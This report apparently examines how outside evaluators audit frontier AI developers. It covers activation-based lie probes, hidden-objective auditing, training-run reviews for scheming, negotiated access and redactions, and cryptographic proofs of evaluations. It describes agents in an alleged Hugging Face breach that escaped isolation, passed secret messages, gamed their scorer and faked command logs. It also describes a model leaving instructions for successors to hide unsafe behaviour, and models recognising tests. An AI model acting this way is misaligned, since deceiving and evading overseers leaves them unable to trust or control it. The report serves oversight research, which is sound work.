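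The cheating developer in this experiment handed over real activations, but from the wrong input. A more determined developer might fabricate the activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test it.

#### Lies

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the prompt called for deception and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

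A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With access to the hidden layer nearest the output, it reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. An auditor in this position would therefore want access to that one layer but would have little reason to request more.

The value of access also varied between models. From the reply text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was the only model for which deeper layers kept helping and extra data could make up for missing layers. A legal requirement based on tests of Gemma might give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

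The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, the model chose a different answer under pressure than it gave in neutral conditions. On these lies, probes trained on the most data scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. More training data tended to make results on new kinds of lie slightly worse. The probes may have partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which would not help detect a model that deceived people without one.

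#### How far the results go

The first two tasks used tiny models and synthetic data, so their figures don't apply directly to a chatbot. The lie data came from real language models, but the probes were trained on lies the models had been told to tell. Goyal and colleagues also had a large set of examples with known answers, which real auditors often lack. Their charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by performance on the test data, and an auditor with one attempt would usually do worse. But a better auditing method might get more out of the same access.

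The experiments also leave out much of what Casper and colleagues want access for. The probes read activations, but the experiments did not involve retraining the models or using gradients to search for harmful prompts. A small benefit from reading deeper layers therefore doesn't show that access to the weights has little value.

### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used an auditing game to compare different kinds of access to a model. In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden objective into a model and ask others to find it. Because the researchers know the objective, they can tell whether a search has succeeded, which is rarely possible with a commercial model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to the API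 did not.

This is good evidence that privileged access can determine whether a team succeeds. However, the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Training data may also be unusually revealing when someone has planted the objective. If an objective emerged gradually from ordinary training, there might be no set of examples that revealed it.

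Later research on deception suggests a smaller benefit from access to activations. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which probes that used a model's activations did only slightly better than black-box methods. They also report that existing lie detectors systematically miss some of the lies in Liars' Bench, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal them.

### What only records and staff can show

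Activations can't tell an evaluator why the developer chose its training data, who saw a worrying test result or what that person did next.

Training records can suggest where to look for problems. For instance, if the people who rated a model's answers came mostly from one social group, an evaluator has good reason to test for that group's biases. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content in widely used training datasets after others had overlooked it. An evaluator who has the data can also investigate whether an outsider planted harmful examples on websites the developer was likely to copy.

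Internal test reports show evaluators what the developer has already tried, so they can try something else. The reports may also reveal that a model failed a dangerous task only because its safeguards were on. Developers sometimes offer a brief assurance instead. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. This was somewhat useful, but METR would have needed the internal results to check it.

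Records of internal use can be valuable even without access to the model. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues, but they found the agents' secret messages and faked logs.

California's claim that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes also depends on this kind of evidence. A court would want to know when an alert appeared, who read it, and whether that person could have stopped the test. A log may show that an alert went off at 2 a.m., but staff may be the only people who can explain why nobody acted. They may remember selectively, and a company that expects outsiders to read its records may write less down.

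Evaluators often need the developer's code and advice to use a model's weights well. Retraining a large model requires settings that can take a developer weeks or months to find. An evaluator who gets the weights for a week without those settings may retrain the model badly and wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability.

### Why tests of the final version can come too late

Tests just before release make the most sense when the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys as examples. A car in a locked factory is unlikely to hurt anyone outside, but an AI agent with internet access can do damage before its developer sells it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught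 that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

UK AISI suggests testing a model whenever it surpasses the previous best model, including during training. This would give an earlier warning even if the institute had only black-box access.

Apollo Research also believes that early evidence can disappear by the end of training. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not want and hides its intentions or abilities. Evaluators would miss such a model in the final tests only if it chose carefully when to misbehave and they could not understand its reasoning well enough. The reasoning of an earlier checkpoint might be easier to understand.

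A developer could hide the problem from itself with a series of sensible repairs. For example, a model might learn to cheat on programming exercises because the automatic grader has a flaw. The developer can fix the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began, or it can keep training and add examples of honest work. Adding examples may remove the cheating, or it may only teach the model to cheat less visibly. If staff repeatedly respond to worrying reasoning by training the model on reasoning that looks better, clean reasoning is no longer good evidence that the model is safe.

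Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine checkpoints, training data and a record of the developer's decisions. Tests of checkpoints could show when a tendency appeared. The data could show whether training had rewarded it, and whether the cause was one faulty dataset or a pressure spread across hundreds of exercises. An evaluator could use the decision record to count how often the developer had trained away a warning sign. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo is to use such evidence to assess, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developer.

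GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, shows why the records matter. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes OpenAI's finding that, during training, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. In its own tests, Apollo Research found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Both findings can be true, since OpenAI may have corrected the behaviour and Apollo was measuring something broader. But someone who read only Apollo's result would not know that the behaviour had appeared during training.

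Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. It also admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model outside experiments. Its case for keeping and sharing a record of decisions is still persuasive, because developers can do this fairly cheaply and the record would also help with more ordinary failures. The case for giving outsiders all the training data is weaker for now, because Apollo concedes that the methods for analysing the data do not yet exist. It suggests starting with a small portion of the data or an old training run.

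### What full access leaves unsettled

Even an evaluator with the weights, the records and plenty of time would struggle to interpret a large model. Researchers have thoroughly explained how networks perform some simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues describe doing the same at scale as an open problem. Activations are numbers, so an evaluator has to show that a particular pattern corresponds to deception and not, for example, to a difficult question.

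Tests that use access to a model's internals can also raise false alarms. Some of these tests change the model's activations directly instead of changing the prompt, which makes certain weaknesses easier to find. But if the altered model gives instructions for a bomb, there may be no prompt that would produce the same activations in practice. The result is a reason to search further, but it does not show that a user could cause the failure.

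Lie detectors also produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare, as automatic graders do with rare failures. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, more than 98% of the replies it flags will be honest.

Evaluators have more reason to look inside a model when it can recognise tests. Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark did this more than any model it had tested before May 2026, and it argues that external evaluators now need deeper access, including white-box access (Apollo Research, 2026). An evaluator who can read a model's activations might notice that it is treating a conversation as a test even if it never says so. But a detector for this would need training on known examples, and it might fail on unfamiliar ones, as the lie detectors did. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien also wants policymakers to ensure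 that models' written reasoning remains readable, which would give evaluators another way to check whether a model has recognised a test.

Even with deeper access, it is still difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can't establish the limit of a model's abilities. Retraining the model makes the search for abilities more thorough, but it still can't establish that limit.

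Changes after release can also make a correct conclusion out of date. If a customer connects the model to new laboratory software six months later, the model might gain a dangerous ability even though its weights have not changed since the evaluation.

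## How independent the evaluators are

Giving evaluators deep access is of limited use to the public if the developer also decides what they may look for and publish. In 2026, outside evaluators who wanted to do more than query a public model usually had to negotiate terms with the company whose model they wanted to evaluate.

An evaluator is independent to the extent that the developer can't influence what it finds or reports. Five questions help to judge this:

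- Who pays for the evaluation?
- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who sets the questions?
- Who controls access to the evidence?
- Who can alter the report?

A developer can shape the result with only one of these powers. For example, it might leave the report unedited but let the evaluator test only whether a model can write malicious software. The report may be accurate but omit that the model gives dangerous medical advice. The answers to the five questions show where a developer could have influenced an evaluation, but not whether it did.

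### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face has had only one external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July, and three researchers carried it out over six days at the company's offices. Two worked for METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms they worked under in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

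METR took no payment, but the researchers accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. That is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*, so OpenAI probably had little financial influence over them.

Access gave OpenAI more influence. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their findings, but a rule against fees would not remove that pressure.

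The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had published a day earlier for investigations of this kind, such as what instructions the agents had received and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, had contributed to their behaviour.

That was a fair question, because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. But METR's published list of questions also included whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigation covered none of these. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and plans to fix the problem.

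The agreed dates also excluded other incidents from the outside investigation. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that they compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. California's lawsuit depends partly on what OpenAI knew about earlier escapes, and the investigation can't help establish that.

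OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger, overlapping set of 1,196. To see how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' main message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not handed over a flattering selection, although OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board.

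The three researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and search its training data for similar behaviour. Without that access, the three researchers could describe what the agents had done but could not test whether they would do it again.

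OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The researchers' private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers say it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes. Outsiders can't judge how much those changes mattered without seeing the drafts.

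Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and AI agents did much of the reading. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied about the evidence, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

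The investigation still found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and secondarily to find solutions. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had solved each task, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

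The researchers also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked part of the record by showing one command while running another. All the examples they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI could cite this if California argued that the agents had deceived the company within the meaning of SB 53. The state could answer that the scorer was part of OpenAI's controls, and that a faked record misleads anyone who reads it.

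OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model. The outside researchers found that this model was behind about 95% of the agents, which supports OpenAI's account. However, they did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its other claims.

### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

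METR staff were also working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October that year, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. If AI makes this work much faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the estimate very uncertain, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

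The most precise evidence comes from an index Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark results into one score. If a developer's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the developer is improving 1.9 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic since October 2025 is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had already published lower figures than METR's. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz, and its card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR said its figure was higher than the one for Haiku because it included newer, unreleased models. The September statement is compatible with METR's estimate, since "1.5 or more" sets only a minimum. But METR worked from scores that Anthropic supplied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate tests would have been.

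METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. If that share applies to the extra speed, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

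### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

Readers can't check several of METR's main conclusions. For example, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but the public can't see enough of Anthropic's internal data to test this. METR also found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. METR is not confident in the finding because its view changed several times as it received more information. Even where benchmark results for unreleased models are public, outsiders can't repeat the tests.

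METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should. METR also had incomplete information, because Anthropic withheld some relevant data it considered too sensitive. METR's interviews, about 15 in total, covered a wide range of subjects but left out the most sensitive ones.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a strong argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a government that could read them in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full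 report, by subpoena if necessary.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out. News that its research had doubled in speed may have appealed to investors while alarming people who fear losing control of AI. The company's willingness to let METR publish this result is therefore weak evidence that it would allow a purely damaging one to be published.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in the company's February report, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version. In November, METR reviewed the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group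 says*. METR can evidently criticize a company it depends on for access.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

McCandlish said the study of research speed was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. Anthropic announced the first of these, a team of six METR employees, on 15 October. They have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

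Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its model architecture because the evaluators may also work for competitors. It is generally willing to share such details after an internal review if an assessment needs them. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The concern about leaks has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

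The embedded team has better publication terms than METR had for its study of research speed. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may object publicly without revealing the redacted text. But Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, so it may still redact much of the same kind of evidence.

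Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Its review may come close to the outside assessment that the LessWrong reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card wanted, but Anthropic decides whether the public sees the result. The company said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after this review.

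Anthropic compares its arrangement with evaluators to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because outsiders know too little about the banks' risks. It admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or ask the examiner to leave. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent and to own no shares in the company, but it still selects them.

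### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary, and those known in most detail are Apollo's. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will test. In plainer words, they are:

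- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to work covertly against the company.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke such behaviour, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

The claim about internal use is a good one to test because a single confirmed attempt would refute it. Proving it is much harder, because Apollo would need nearly complete records and might still miss an attempt that OpenAI's monitors had also missed. Apollo can't assume that the reasoning would have revealed such an attempt, since that is another claim it is testing.

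Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions.

The terms on interviews are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees, and Apollo may publish what they tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team ignored an alert, and Apollo can find no record of the alert. If OpenAI declined to confirm her account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but could not publish what she said. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also lets the company block publication of testimony when records are missing, which may be when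 testimony matters most.

METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In such training, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards it for good results. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. A month earlier, it had proposed that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar work. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, Mother Jones reported.

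Independent evaluation can be useful even when access is limited. In October, METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses.

Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is true, Goodfire values its independence from OpenAI. But because Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI, the public has less reason to treat it as an outside check.

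None of these known terms amounts to the employee-level access that Altman pledged. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord. He welcomes the agreements but sees them as a retreat from Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve or reject individual members of the evaluators' teams.

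OpenAI defends its approach by calling the agreements a first phase, with more embedded work to follow. In the announcement quoted by ITPro, it argues that some investigations need long periods on site with sensitive systems, while others can rely on released models or public documents. It also says the access will help evaluators "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Different tasks need different access, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI should choose which employees Apollo can interview.

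Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that OpenAI and Anthropic had negotiated for significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. An evaluator's independence therefore depends partly on how well it negotiates, and a small or new organization may have to accept worse terms than METR.

### California's laws and the credit-rating comparison

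A law could set minimum terms so that evaluators would not have to negotiate them one by one. California has started with SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover standards and a registry for evaluators, and Governor Newsom issued an executive order to speed up this work. The experts he asked to advise on requiring embedded evaluators were due to report in November 2026.

Standards can define conflicts of interest, and a registry can help the public see who offers evaluations. But they don't by themselves give evaluators access to a model or stop a developer from picking the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. The experts' answer to Newsom's question could therefore matter more than either law.

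Keller Scholl has compared AI evaluators with credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating and can choose the agency, so a strict agency may lose business to a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to many investments based on home loans that later lost much of their value. Many investors had relied on the ratings instead of examining the loans themselves.

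The comparison with rating agencies fits paid evaluators best. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, so it can't lose a paying client to a more lenient competitor. But it needs access to developers' models as much as a rating agency needs fees. A developer that disliked METR's reports could invite another evaluator next time, leaving METR with little new to say about that company's internal models. The Hugging Face researchers admitted that evaluators think about the risk of losing access while they write.

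One argument for licensing is that a government could change these incentives. It could bar evaluators from owning shares in developers or selling them other services, and take away the licences of evaluators that do careless work. It could also assign evaluators to developers and pay them from a charge on the whole industry. Developers could then no longer drop a strict evaluator or choose a lenient one.

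Credit ratings show the risk of a weaker kind of licensing. The US government had officially recognized the main rating agencies for decades before 2008, and many financial rules relied on their ratings. This brought the agencies business and prestige, but borrowers still chose and paid them. A state licence could likewise make an AI evaluator look more independent than it is.

Illinois may run into this problem when its yearly audits begin in 2028, because SB 315 requires the auditor to be independent but the developer hires it. Licensing also has drawbacks. Few people know how to test frontier models, so a regulator may license much the same small group that developers choose now. Requiring every evaluator to have a licence would also shut out university researchers who test public chatbots with ordinary accounts, and they are among the few evaluators who don't need a developer's permission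 to begin.

### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it does not have to please developers to keep its income. It can design its own tests and keep a permanent staff. A government may still have its own interests, such as attracting investment from AI companies.

The institute is much less independent when it comes to access to models. A developer that expects a bad result can refuse a test, as Anthropic was free to do with Mythos 5.1, so the models the institute tests may not be representative of all the models companies build.

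How fully an evaluator's findings are published depends partly on the developer. Anthropic printed the institute's findings on Opus 5 word for word in its system card, so it could not soften them in a summary. OpenAI kept more discretion. In its answers to a survey, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch, and it named the British and American government institutes among the groups it worked with. But it promised to report their findings in system cards only "where possible and relevant", a condition that could easily let a developer leave out an embarrassing finding as not relevant.

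The European Commission comes closest to the examiners in Anthropic's banking comparison, because its powers under the AI Act don't depend on a developer's consent. Its main weakness is that it needs enough skilled people to use those powers.

The table compares the main cases. All of them except the Commission's depend on the developer's agreement.

| Case | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the questions | Who controls access | Who can alter the report |
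|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | No fee; OpenAI gave about $400,000 in free model use | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | Seven agreed questions, one added by OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact anything not public |
| METR's study of research speed | No fee | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Scope defined in advance | Anthropic, which withheld some data | Anthropic could redact anything not public |
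| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | No fee | Anthropic | Covers risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic, in narrow categories; METR may object publicly |
| OpenAI's four agreements | METR takes no fee | OpenAI, often down to individual team members | Differs by evaluator; METR sets priorities within one training run | OpenAI | Apollo must accept some redactions, but may explain their effect |
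| UK AISI | Taxpayers | The government runs the institute, but the developer must agree to a test | The institute | The developer | The developer decides what enters its system card |
| European Commission under the AI Act | Public funds | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission can demand access | The developer has no veto |

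## Checking a claim without revealing the model

Developers restrict evaluators' access partly to protect the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that an advanced model can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that governments also worry about what someone could do with a stolen copy. If a developer could prove a statement about a model without revealing its weights, outsiders would depend less on the developer's goodwill. Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware can help with this.

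### Commitments

A commitment is a short string that identifies a file. To make one, the developer runs the model's weights through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a string of, for example, 64 characters, and publishes the result. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. A developer that later swaps the model therefore can't pass off the new weights as the old ones. Outsiders also can't recover the weights from the string.

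A fingerprint alone doesn't show how the model behaves, and it doesn't help a customer who can't see which file the developer's machines are running. Someone has to connect the fingerprint to a test result or to an answer.

### Proving a score

Let *c* be the published fingerprint, *D* a test and *s* the score that the developer claims. The developer wants to prove this statement:

There are weights *w* such that commit(*w*) = *c* and score(*w*, *D*) = *s*.

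The developer claims to have weights *w* that match the published fingerprint *c* and get the score *s* on the test *D*. Everyone knows *c*, *D* and *s*, but only the developer knows *w*. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that anyone can check to confirm that the claim is true, without learning anything else about *w*. Producing a valid proof of a false claim would take far more computing power than anyone has.

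*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes software that builds such proofs for many kinds of model. The software first turns the model into a long list of arithmetic rules that a correct calculation must satisfy. To prove that 17 divided by 5 rounds down to 3, for example, the developer supplies the remainder, 2. The rules are that 3 × 5 + 2 equals 17 and that 2 is less than 5.

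The software then encodes the rules as polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x*. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. If a developer cheats in even one step, its polynomial will differ from the correct one almost everywhere, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose the error. With a degree of one billion and 10<sup>75</sup> points to choose from, the chance of missing it is at most one in 10<sup>66</sup>. Checking a proof is therefore much faster than repeating the calculation.

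The developer makes a proof for each answer in the test. Each proof includes the fingerprint, so a checker can confirm that all the answers came from the same weights. The developer can publish every answer, which lets others look for problems that don't show in the overall score, such as worse results for one group of people. But competitors could train a copycat model on the answers. To prevent that, the developer can add a proof that reveals only the overall score.

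### From toy models to 32 billion parameters

The largest language model in the 2024 experiments had only 250,000 parameters. Proving one token of its output took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file, but checking the proof took less than three seconds. Each token needs its own proof, so a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would have taken a single machine about a month. South and colleagues acknowledged that their system was too slow for frontier models.

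Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Meta's Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The proof took about six and a half minutes to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, with proofs of about 3.6 kilobytes for each part of a layer. The toolkit that South and colleagues used ran out of memory in the same experiments.

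In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, *Sable* (2026) reported proofs for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a model in that size range, that took 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, or roughly 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. However, the system does not yet hide the weights, so a developer of a closed model couldn't use it.

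A rival system, FlashProve, does hide them. According to *Sable*, it has proved the output of a much larger model on one GPU, taking 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters would take 56 seconds to prove, and a test with 3,000 such answers would take about two days. A developer could afford this, but the rate may not hold. FlashProve's result is for texts of about 1,000 tokens, and the computation needed for a model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, rises steeply with length. Proving the work of an agent that runs for millions of tokens, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, would be far harder.

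*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that saves time by proving less. The developer commits to all the values in a calculation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12. But the developer has to reveal the weights on that path, and a check of one path could miss an error elsewhere.

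### Proofs about training data

A developer can also prove how it trained a model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this called ZkAudit. The developer publishes a commitment to each item of training data and to the final weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. Outsiders can then ask questions about the data or the model, and the developer proves that its answers are correct.

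This could help a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book. In one experiment, researchers proved whether any of 1,020 training photographs of flowers closely resembled a copyright holder's picture. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per photograph. A harder audit examined how changes in the training data would affect a film recommendation system. It required training the system twice and cost $8,456.

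These were small models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time and often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, the proof for a 512-token sample took 131 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need about 80,000 years to cover 10 trillion tokens, so for now a regulator could use such proofs only for spot checks.

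ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic is reluctant to show even to its embedded evaluators. And it can't detect poisoned data (data altered to make the model misbehave), because the proof shows only that the developer trained on the committed files.

### Why evaluators keep tests secret

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because even a perfect score means little if the model has already seen them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such a model to a student who peeked at an exam. A developer may collect the questions without intending to cheat, either from the web or from its own logs of customers' conversations. One study of 31 models found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half.

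Some evaluators therefore never publish their questions. In October 2026, the US government's AI testing centre and Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve useful or harmful ends. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that it was essential that the questions be new to the models. But an evaluator who sends questions through a developer's ordinary API also shows them to the developer. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. For tests of hacking or weapons skills, the questions themselves may be too sensitive to share.

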